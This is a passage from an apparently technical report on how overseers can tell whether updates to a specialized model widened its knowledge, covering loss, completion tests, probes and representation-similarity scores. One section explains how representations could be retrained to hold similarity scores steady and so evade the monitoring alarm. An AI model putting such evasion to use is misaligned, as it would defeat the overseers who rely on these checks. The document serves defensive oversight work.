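Even within one subject, average loss can hide a change in factual knowledge. A tax guide is mostly ordinary English, with few words given to rates, thresholds and deadlines. If those facts account for 5% of the total loss on tax text and an update halves their contribution, the total falls by only 2.5%, which is within the range of Liu's training noise. Testers can avoid this problem by marking the tokens that carry facts and scoring them separately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a related approach, predicting test performance from the losses on individual tokens because the average discards too much information.

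### Whether lower loss means better answers

A fall in loss matters to an overseer mainly if it means the system can do more. Across general-purpose models, loss and capability are often closely related. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes with different training strategies lay on one curve that linked bits per byte to average accuracy on five benchmarks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that loss on one dataset predicts loss on another by a regular formula, even for datasets on which the models never reach high accuracy.

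The link between loss and accuracy weakens when the differences in loss are small. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways to train a model with 150 million parameters. Every method with a lower loss than the baseline also had higher average accuracy, but the methods ranked differently on the two measures, and a loss difference of 0.05 corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on such relationships and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

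These studies also compare models that differ in their overall training, so the models' knowledge of most subjects probably rises together. An overseer usually has to judge an update that may have changed a model's knowledge of one subject, where the relationship between loss and knowledge is less certain. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) examined financial models after compression, which reduces a model's size at some cost in quality. Perplexity on general text correctly ranked the compressed models by how much their performance had dropped on classification tasks, but not on questions involving numbers. One model kept much of its ability to classify but lost most of its ability with numbers, a difference that a single loss figure could not show.

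Loss can fall without any improvement in answers. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), loss on MMLU questions fell steadily as models grew while accuracy stayed flat. The change in loss relative to its starting value was about 48 times the relative change in accuracy, compared with about 0.26 times for arithmetic. According to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), one reason this can happen is that a model that is confident but sometimes wrong can achieve better perplexity than a more accurate but hesitant one. The medical models in *DETER* likewise matched an unfiltered model's loss on biomedical papers long before they matched its knowledge.

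Conversely, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports language models whose loss on held-out text rose late in training while their benchmark scores kept improving. This can happen because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option has the lowest surprisal. If the surprisal of the right answer rises from 4 bits to 5 and that of the best wrong answer rises from 5 to 8, the loss on the right answer is higher, but the model now favors it by 3 bits instead of 1. An unchanged or higher loss on tax text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned no tax law.

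### Right and wrong completions

Comparing options may be a better way to use surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes giving a model the start of a factual statement, such as one about the capital of France, and comparing its surprisal for "Paris", "London" and "Berlin". The start of the sentence is the same each time, so style mostly cancels out, and no ordinary words dilute the result. The paper leaves this test for future work, but Liu ran one of this kind on the courtesy names that educated Chinese people used alongside their given names. For each person, a model ranked four courtesy names by probability.

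Lüshi-1840 ranked the correct courtesy name first for 82% of people who died before 1800 and 35% of those born in 1840 or later. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 73% to 66%. In the controlled series, the models trained with and without the later court records both scored 34% on people born after 1840, although those records had clearly lowered surprisal on the annals. Court records seldom mention courtesy names, so the update had taught the model about the period but not these facts. A completion test detects little beyond the facts it includes, so an overseer also needs to measure loss on ordinary text to notice subjects or facts that nobody thought to test.

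The 34% also shows why chance is a poor baseline. Random guessing among four names gives 25%, but courtesy names often relate in meaning to given names, so a model can exceed 25% without any information about the person. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same problem with economic history. They gave models only the name of a quarter, such as the third quarter of 2015, and checked whether quarters with strong growth received higher scores. A model with no knowledge of the quarters should rank a strong one above a weak one half the time, but one model whose training ended in 2011 did so 60% of the time for quarters from 2012 to 2024, apparently because of general associations with dates and eras.

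The radiology system's reference version can provide a more realistic baseline than chance. If that version ranks the right tax rate first among four options 40% of the time and the current version does so 60% of the time, the relevant gain is 20 points, not the current version's 35-point lead over chance.

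## Probes for out-of-domain concepts

Question tests and surprisal both depend on what a model outputs, so they can miss information that the model holds but doesn't use in the test. A tester who has the weights can look for that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's representations. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to find facts that their models never produced.

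Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the radiology model has learned which towns are on the coast. The test might run as follows:

1. Choose the concept and label the inputs, for example 1,000 towns, half of them coastal and half inland.
2. Put each town's name into several sentences that don't hint at the answer, such as "The patient travelled from Whitby."
3. Feed the sentences to the model and record its representation at the last token of the town's name, in every layer.
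4. Fit a probe for each layer on the sentences about 700 of the towns.
5. Test the probes on the sentences about the other 300.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the town is coastal = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the representation, w contains one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe changes w and b but not the model. Like surprisal, a probe can detect knowledge even when the model refuses to answer. The overseer needs the model's weights, or a supplier willing to run the model and share its activations.

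### Clues in the wording

Even if the probe classifies 85% of the unseen towns correctly, the model may not have learned where the coast is. A representation also carries information about the text itself, including how a name is spelled, and a probe will use any information that separates the two groups. Names like Portsmouth and Southend-on-Sea contain words related to the sea, and the probe could learn that pattern from the 700 training towns and apply it to the other 300.

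In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to four open models to predict three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation, and whether it asks for an action such as a booking. The probes got all three right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 test requests, where guessing would score 12.5%. Classifiers that used only the text of the requests scored 83–86%, so most of the probes' accuracy could be achieved from the wording alone.

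The researchers then tried 220 requests with misleading wording. One asked about a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a request for live data, but the request itself contained the answer. Accuracy fell to 58–62% for the probes and 36–39% for the text classifiers. The probes evidently used more than the clues that the text classifiers found, but misleading wording could still cause errors.

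An overseer can test whether the probe relies on spelling by using towns whose names mislead or give no clue about whether they are coastal. Stockport is inland, and Whitby is on the coast, though nothing in its name suggests the sea. If the probe is as accurate on a few hundred names like these as on the rest, spelling probably doesn't explain its success.

Factual concepts have the advantage that a probe is less able to learn them from the text alone. A request contains enough information to tell whether it needs a calculation, so a probe with enough examples might learn to do that by itself. The sentence about Whitby doesn't include the town's location, so a probe that wasn't trained on Whitby has to rely on what the model has learned, apart from any clues in the name. That information may still be shallow. The model might only associate Whitby with fish and holidays, which would be enough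 to classify many towns correctly without any knowledge of where the coast runs.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorization is another risk. If the same towns appear in the training and test sentences, a probe can learn to recognize each name and recall its label. Hewitt and Liang introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier gives each word one of 45 grammatical tags, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

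selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer is an extra stage of computation that lets a probe learn more complicated rules. All four probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the two largest could also learn about 93% of the random ones, so their high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made the random ones much harder to memorize. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one of the larger probes did slightly better on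 random answers (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

A control task works only if the same items appear in training and testing. No probe of any size could predict random labels for unseen towns, so control accuracy would be about 50%. Testing on unseen towns already keeps a probe from scoring well by memorizing individual labels. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A concept such as "this paragraph describes a taxable sale" would be hard to test this way, because paragraphs rarely repeat.

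### When control accuracy changes

Hewitt and Liang's method treats control accuracy as a measure of the probe's ability to memorize. If it measured only that, the same probe should do equally well on the control task with any model's representations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by fitting probes to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 and to a copy with randomly reset weights.

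| Probe | Model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT-2 | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Linear | Random weights | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| With hidden layers | GPT-2 | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| With hidden layers | Random weights | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the larger one, although neither probe had changed. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, probably because training makes it easier to tell words apart. The experiment also shows why raw accuracy needs a baseline. The larger probe got 48% of the real tags right using an untrained network, whereas always choosing the most common tag would have scored 13%.

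This complicates comparisons between versions. Suppose an overseer applies the coastal-town test to both versions of the radiology model, with different sentences about the same towns in training and testing:

| | Reference version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real labels | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on random labels | 60% | 70% |
| Selectivity | 25 points | 20 points |

It is not safe to conclude from the rise in accuracy that the model has learned some geography, or from the fall in selectivity that it has lost some. The probe had the same design both times, so the 10-point rise in control accuracy must come from the representations or from chance. The corrections may have mentioned many of these towns, so that the model now distinguishes their names more clearly. The probe could then memorize more of the real labels, which alone could raise accuracy on them by 5 points.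 But the model could also have learned where some of the towns are, and selectivity could still fall if their names became more distinct at the same time.

Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern when they compared two layers of ELMo. Probes on the first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, and they leave open which layer represents grammar better.

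Selectivity is also noisier than accuracy. If each percentage in the example comes from 1,000 independent test sentences, the 5-point rise in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points and is clearly more than sampling noise. The change in selectivity combines four percentages, so its standard error is about 2.6 points, and the 5-point fall is not quite significant at the 95% level.

The overseer can resolve much of the uncertainty by repeating the comparison on towns the probe was not trained on. If accuracy still rises by about 5 points, including on names that give no clue, the model has probably gained some knowledge of these towns. If the rise disappears, the probe was probably memorizing more labels.

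### Description length

Selectivity depends heavily on the size of the probe. Belinkov describes an alternative that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, which measures how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. As with the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, the tester adds up the probe's surprisal on each batch of labels, measured just before the probe trains on that batch.

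Encoding 1,000 labels divided evenly between "coastal" and "inland" takes 1,000 bits if the probe has no useful information. If the total is 600 bits for the reference version and 350 for the current one, the probe needed less information from the labels to find the concept in the current version. A large probe gains little from memorizing labels under this measure, because each label counts toward the total before the probe has trained on it.

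Description length doesn't solve the problem of clues in the wording. It could fall just because an update made the spelling of town names easier to read from the representations.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a chosen property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help the models with their task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. A concept that a probe can detect but the model can't use doesn't count as widened knowledge.

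Testers can check for use by changing the representation and watching what the model does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe two such interventions. The first, amnesic probing, removes the part of the representation that the probe reads. For a linear probe with weights w:

new h = h − ((h · w) ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

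After this step, h · w is zero, so the probe gets the same result for every town. The tester then asks the model, for example, which of two towns has a harbor. If the model makes many more mistakes than before, and removing a random direction causes far fewer additional mistakes, it was probably using the information.

The second intervention, activation patching, copies part of the model's representation of one input into its representation of another. For example, the tester copies the part that the probe uses from the representation of a sentence about Whitby into that of a sentence about Stockport. If the model then becomes more likely to output that Stockport has a harbor, that part of the representation probably influences the model's answers about geography.

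Removing one direction can damage other concepts or leave some of the information behind. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Both interventions also need a task on which the concept affects the model's output, so a model that refuses every question about towns needs a less direct test, such as measuring the probability it gives to the word "harbor".

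### A baseline built from the text

The models in Choo and colleagues' study show why a probe's score should be compared with what can be predicted from the text alone. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) develops this idea for the related problem of detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. A probe is used to distinguish suspect questions from ones the model has not seen. It may succeed because the model represents familiar questions differently, or because the two sets differ in topic or style.

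Braun therefore built a second classifier from the surface differences between the sets. It uses character sequences, length, punctuation, the average of the model's input token embeddings, and the probability an unrelated model gives the text.

excess separability = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the surface classifier

The surface classifier correctly sorted about 86% of passages in a widely used test set whose two groups came from different periods. This is a serious problem because a probe could succeed on such data even if the model had memorized none of it. Braun's procedure therefore gives no verdict in such cases.

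Simply subtracting the baseline turned out to be unreliable. Braun simulated data with no effect to find and varied the number of features in the surface classifier:

| Features in the surface classifier | Its accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65% | 3% |
| 400 | 61% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 99% |

The surface classifier became less accurate when it had more features to fit from the same number of examples, so the probe appeared to have found something beyond the surface features. A tester could produce a false alarm almost every time just by choosing a baseline with too many features.

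Braun addressed this by testing how the probe's accuracy varies between layers, because a baseline that is the same for every layer then cancels out. But surface features can also be easier to read in some layers than in others. To correct for this, Braun divided the unseen questions into two groups by a surface feature and measured how well probes could separate those groups at each layer. On real models, this correction added a lot of noise. The p-value of one apparently clear detection rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for that noise.

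An overseer who compares two versions on the same sentences faces a simpler version of this problem. A classifier that uses only the text gets the same score, B, both times, so it cancels out:

(90 − B) − (85 − B) = 5 points

The baseline is still useful for judging each version separately. If a baseline using only the text scores 84%, the reference version's 85% is almost no evidence that it knew where the towns were. But the 5-point gain could come from surface features that have become easier for the probe to read. The overseer can check this by fitting a separate probe to a surface feature, such as whether a name contains "port" or "mouth". If that probe improves as much as the coastal one, the update may only have changed how the model represents spelling.

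### Keeping or refitting the probe

An overseer who tests a system every month can fit one probe to the reference version and reuse it, or fit a new probe to each version. Reusing the old probe takes less work and avoids the noise of a new fit, but it detects widening poorly.

One reason is that an update can move information within the representation. Suppose a model has two activations, and the first is 1 for coastal towns and −1 for inland ones. A probe fitted to this model reads the first activation. If an update moves the information to the second activation and leaves only noise in the first, the old probe's accuracy falls to about 50%, while a probe fitted after the update still scores 100%. Real changes are usually less extreme, but Barez and colleagues report that the directions representing some features can rotate during further training.

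A more basic problem arises when the reference version doesn't have the concept at all. A probe fitted to that version has nothing to find, so its weights mostly reflect noise or surface clues. It would probably stay near 50% even if a later version learned the location of every town. Using both methods together gives more information, as these invented results show:

| Old probe on reference version | Old probe on current version | New probe on current version | Likely explanation |
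|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 84% | 85% | Little has changed |
| 85% | 60% | 85% | The information has moved |
| 52% | 51% | 80% | The concept has become readable |

Only the last row suggests widening, and the overseer would still have to rule out surface clues.

Refitting gives a fair comparison only if everything else stays the same, including the sentences, the labels, the split between training and test towns, the size of the probe and the method for choosing its settings. Testers should also refit each probe several times with different random seeds to see how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. If they report only the best layer, they should choose it using a separate group of towns. Testing 20 concepts in each of 32 layers means 640 probes a month, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than with 20 question tests.

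A new base model makes the comparison harder. If its representations contain a different number of activations, the old probe can't run on them. A new probe can run on them, but extra activations may make it easier to fit, whatever the model knows.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest example of using probes to track a specialized system over time. It examines a version of DeepMind's AlphaZero that started with random weights and learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps and probed them for human chess concepts.

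Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring rules people wrote by hand. These include how freely the pieces can move, how safe the king is, and an overall judgment of who is ahead. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A program calculated the correct value of each concept for positions from human games, and every copy of the network received the same positions.

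McGrath and colleagues fitted a new linear probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved copy, using up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on others. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored the probe as follows:

r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) ÷ (the total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the board position that the network receives as input, and to random target values. The first control matters for simple concepts. For example, a probe can count a player's pieces from the input alone, so a high score on that concept doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

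The score for Stockfish's overall judgment was very low early in training and began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, it was above 0.75 in the network's later layers, and it leveled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed rapidly in this period, which makes it more likely that the network was using what the probes found. A second training run from scratch gave very similar results.

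The rising scores are strong evidence that the network's internal knowledge of chess was growing. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so only changes in the network could have raised them. The starting point was also unusually clear, because a network with random weights has no knowledge of chess. But an overseer comparing monthly updates has to detect much smaller changes in a model that already has extensive knowledge.

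The results are less clear about exactly what the network had learned because, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can't distinguish a concept from something closely related to it. They examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 where the estimate favored White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to account for such a capture, because the program separately searches through the moves that follow. The probe was probably picking up AlphaZero's own assessment of the position, which only partly overlaps with Stockfish's.

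All these concepts were also within AlphaZero's domain. A chess position contains everything needed to calculate them, so the labels were exact and took almost no effort to produce. For subjects outside a system's domain, testers usually have to collect the labels themselves, and people may disagree about which labels are correct.

### What a failed probe leaves open

Some chess concepts, many of them involving pawns, never became readable from AlphaZero's activations, even though it played at a superhuman level. McGrath and colleagues designed their probes to use only a small share of the activations. They suggest this may have made pawn concepts harder to detect, because a board usually has more pawns than other pieces.

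Other concepts were readable only in certain layers. Scores for threats peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, perhaps because the network had already used the information or had stored it in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. A tester who examined only the last layer could have concluded that the network contained little information about threats. Scores also depended on how a concept was defined, with probes for the general level of threat doing fairly poorly and probes for specific threats, such as an immediate checkmate, doing well.

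Braun gives a more direct example of a probe missing what a model knows. Other researchers had deliberately trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on randomly selected benchmark questions, repeating them up to 50 times. According to Braun, the model had demonstrably memorized these questions, but the probes did not reliably distinguish them from the questions left out. This test measured familiarity with particular questions, not knowledge of a subject, so its sensitivity may not carry over to other probes, but it shows that even a carefully designed probe can miss information a model has.

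Barez and colleagues list low probe accuracy among the results that don't justify concluding that a model lacks a property. As a positive control, the overseer could train a copy of the radiology model on the locations of some invented towns and confirm that it can answer questions about them. If a probe can then separate the coastal towns from the inland ones, a low score on real towns is better evidence that the original model doesn't know where they are, at least if it would store facts about real towns in a similar way.

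Even a very sensitive probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to test. McGrath and colleagues could draw concepts from centuries of chess theory and the source code of a chess program, but nobody has a similar list of everything outside radiology. A probe for coastal towns would not detect that the model had learned tax law. A broader probe, such as one for "text about tax", wouldn't help much either, because almost any language model can distinguish text about tax from text about sports by its vocabulary. The probe would probably score close to 100% on both versions, whether or not the update had taught the model any tax law. Comparing the two versions' representations as a whole avoids the need to choose a concept.

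## Similarity scores between versions of a model's representations

A similarity score expresses how alike two sets of representations are as a single number. To monitor the radiology model, an overseer could collect a fixed set of texts, perhaps 10,000 passages on many subjects, feed them to the reference version, and record each passage's representation in a chosen layer. After every update, the overseer would feed the same passages to the current version, calculate the similarity score between the two sets of representations, and investigate if it fell below a threshold.

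The method needs the weights of both versions, or a supplier willing to share activations. Nobody has to write questions or label examples, and one pass through the texts takes far less computing than retraining copies. Like the training tests, the method misses knowledge in a document store. It also assumes that learning a new subject lowers the score noticeably and that a harmless update does not.

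### CKA and Procrustes distance

The best-known score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate the linear version, the overseer puts the reference version's representations into a table X, with one row per passage and one column per activation, and the current version's into a table Y. After subtracting each column's average from that column:

CKA = ‖X′Y‖² ÷ (‖X′X‖ × ‖Y′Y‖)

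Here X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. X′Y measures how strongly each activation in one version varies together with each activation in the other. CKA can also be understood as comparing how the two versions relate passages to each other. If both versions represent a tax guide and a lease as similar to each other and unlike a poem, that agreement raises the score, even if the versions use different activations to represent them.

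Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two tables remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

squared distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖X′Y‖∗

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions). *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first centers each table and scales it to a norm of 1, so the squared distance ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2.

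Each similarity measure ignores certain changes by design, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains.

| Change to the representations | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the activations | Ignores | Ignores |
| Rotating or reflecting all of them together | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiplying every activation by the same number | Ignores | Ignores only after scaling |
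| Adding the same amounts to every passage's representation | Ignores | Ignores only after centering |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Detects | Detects |

Ignoring rotations is useful because an update can rotate a model's features without adding information, which is one reason an old probe can fail on a new version. Some measures also ignore uneven stretching, on the grounds that the next layer could undo it. According to the survey, the researchers who introduced CKA object that such measures generally treat all representations as equivalent when a layer has more activations than there are test inputs. An alarm that used 2,000 passages and 4,000 activations would then give a perfect similarity score after almost any update.

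### What a new concept does to the score

Suppose the reference version's representations vary in ten uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1. An update leaves these unchanged and adds an eleventh uncorrelated direction with variance v, which records something new, such as whether a passage describes a taxable sale. After division by the number of passages, ‖X′Y‖² is 10, ‖X′X‖ is √10 and ‖Y′Y‖ is √(10 + v²), so:

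CKA = 10 ÷ (√10 × √(10 + v²)) = 1 ÷ √(1 + v²/10)

With both tables scaled to a norm of 1, the same change gives:

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2 ÷ √(1 + v/10)

The table compares two sizes of new direction with an update that adds no information and only doubles the size of one existing direction.

| Update | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| New direction, v = 1 | 0.953 | 0.093 |
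| New direction, v = 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.010 |
| One old direction doubled, nothing new | 0.822 | 0.070 |

CKA may change very little when a model gains a new concept. Reducing the new direction's variance by a factor of ten reduces the drop in CKA by a factor of about 93, because the formula squares the variance. The same reduction shrinks Procrustes distance only about ninefold, so Procrustes distance is better at detecting small directions. A bigger problem for an alarm is that stretching an old direction (last row) lowers CKA nearly four times as much as adding a new direction as strong as any of the original ten. With a threshold of 0.9, an alarm would therefore miss both updates that added a direction and flag only the one that stretched an old direction.

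The variance of a direction also depends on which passages are used. An activation that is 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest has a variance of 1. If the activation is 2 only on passages about taxable sales, and those are 1% of the total, its variance is about 0.04 and CKA is about 0.9999. Using only passages about taxable sales would not help, because the activation would be 2 on all of them and centering would remove it. An overseer needs a separate score for each subject, based on passages that differ in the details a model might learn.

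### How well the scores follow function

Ding and colleagues tested similarity measures the way statisticians evaluate diagnostic tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity).

To test sensitivity, they removed principal components (uncorrelated directions, ranked by variance) from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They used a probe to check how well the remaining representation could distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity score more than retraining from a different random seed did.

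| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis) finds the combinations of activations that correlate most strongly between two networks. It was the most sensitive of the three but failed the specificity test. When Ding and colleagues compared two copies of BERT trained from different seeds, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA and Procrustes distance were less affected by the seed.

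This experiment tested only losses, but its result also applies to widening. CKA gives the same score whichever version comes first, so gaining those components would produce the same score as losing them. Probe accuracy could therefore have risen from 63% to 80% before CKA could distinguish the change from the difference between seeds. That difference is a loose threshold for a monthly update, which usually changes a model less than retraining it from scratch does. A tighter threshold would detect smaller changes.

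A second set of results is more encouraging, because it suggests that similarity on familiar inputs can reflect how models handle unfamiliar ones. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences but scored from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words even though one doesn't follow from the other. Using only ordinary sentences, they calculated the distance between each copy's representations and those of the best copy. These distances still correlated with the differences in accuracy on the difficult pairs, at 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA.

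The relationship was much weaker in 100 smaller models that also differed in their original training. In these models, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.23 for a test involving antonyms, and 0.07 and 0.12 for one involving numbers.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, covering 24 measures and six tests on language, image and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, but even for language it was unreliable in individual tests. For copies of BERT trained on film reviews, its correlation was 0.48 with differences in the models' output probabilities and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. The copies differed only in their training seeds, so there may have been little difference in accuracy to detect.

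How the data is prepared also affects the result. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they scale the tables before comparing them. It tests whether each version can separate BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random ones. The version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86, where 1 is a perfect score. An overseer who tried several methods after an update and reported the most favorable result could reach almost any conclusion, so the overseer has to commit to a method before the first update.

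### Changing the score without changing behavior

CKA can drop because of a shift in representations that makes no difference to the model's task. Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed this with a small image classifier in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They took its last-layer representations of 10,000 images and moved all the images in one class further from the others, without crossing the boundaries that separate the classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to near 0, although a single classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

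Moving a single image far enough had a similar effect. One damaged document among an overseer's 10,000 passages could cause a false alarm in the same way. The overseer can check for this by recalculating the score without the passages that changed most. If a few passages account for the whole drop, someone can read them.

Davari and colleagues also changed the scores deliberately. They retrained a network to match a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while continuing to give its original outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when they made all its layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% when they made them as different as possible. Networks retrained to produce grids of scores that looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin had accuracies of 85.5% and 85.3%.

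These experiments altered the similarity between layers of one network, not between two versions. A supplier could probably use the same technique to keep each update's representations close to those of the reference version, at least on passages the supplier knew about. Davari and colleagues did not test whether a network can learn a new subject under that constraint, but the example with eleven directions suggests it could. Keeping the passages secret would make the technique harder to use, but secrecy is difficult if the supplier has to run the passages through the model.

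High scores can also be misleading in early layers. Davari and colleagues compared a trained image classifier with one that had memorized random labels and one that had received no training. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA, although they responded to very different visual patterns. Much of the similarity probably came from the images, since two pictures that look alike tend to produce similar activations in any network. Likewise, two versions of a language model could both represent two tax guides as similar because the guides share vocabulary, regardless of what tax knowledge either version has.

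Davari and colleagues say that many applications of CKA may never encounter these problems, and they don't argue against using it in general. They advise particular caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was produced. A hospital that receives monthly updates from a supplier is in that position.

### Which passages to use

Scores also depend on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured this with 64 image models and 23 image collections. For each collection, the researchers calculated CKA between every pair of models, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one collection were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation between collections was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Scores on two collections of medical images and one of aircraft agreed with scores on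 almost none of the others.

This study compared separately trained image models, so the figures may not apply to successive versions of one language model. But the result for medical images suggests that radiology reports would be a poor choice of test passages, even though a hospital could collect them easily and the supplier would not object. A score based on them could stay high while the model's representations of leases and tax guides changed substantially, or fall because the model had improved at radiology.

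The link between similarity and performance also varied with the images. On collections that covered a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. This is another reason to score each subject separately, although the overseer must then choose the subjects, which a general score was partly meant to avoid. The choice is still broader than with a probe, because a set of varied passages about tax might reveal a change that nobody had thought to label.

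The study found that a diverse sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA for a collection the size of ImageNet, which has more than a million.

### Scores during continued training

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes CKA as a standard tool for following a model through further training, and cites earlier work that used CKA to find that training BERT on a task mainly changed its top layers. An overseer should therefore score several layers separately, since a score from a stable lower layer could miss a change higher up. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) applies CKA to robot models that learn one task after another. The researchers fed both versions identical recorded observations, frame by frame, to make the comparison fair, but they still interpret the size of the differences "with caution".

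The most relevant evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was taught new tasks by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers chose models from each group with similar accuracy on the new task and compared their representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. They used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of passages that are close neighbors in both versions.

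The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although the two models had reached similar accuracy on the new task. The score therefore doesn't measure how much a model has learned. It tracked losses in general ability more closely. In the study's main experiments, supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on unrelated tests much more than reinforcement learning did. An alarm based on this score would have been more likely to go off for the model that had lost general ability.

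The comparison is limited as evidence about widening. The paragraphs were deliberately unrelated to the training tasks, so the score was unlikely to reflect the new skill directly. An overseer who doesn't know what an update contained could easily choose passages that are just as unrelated to it.

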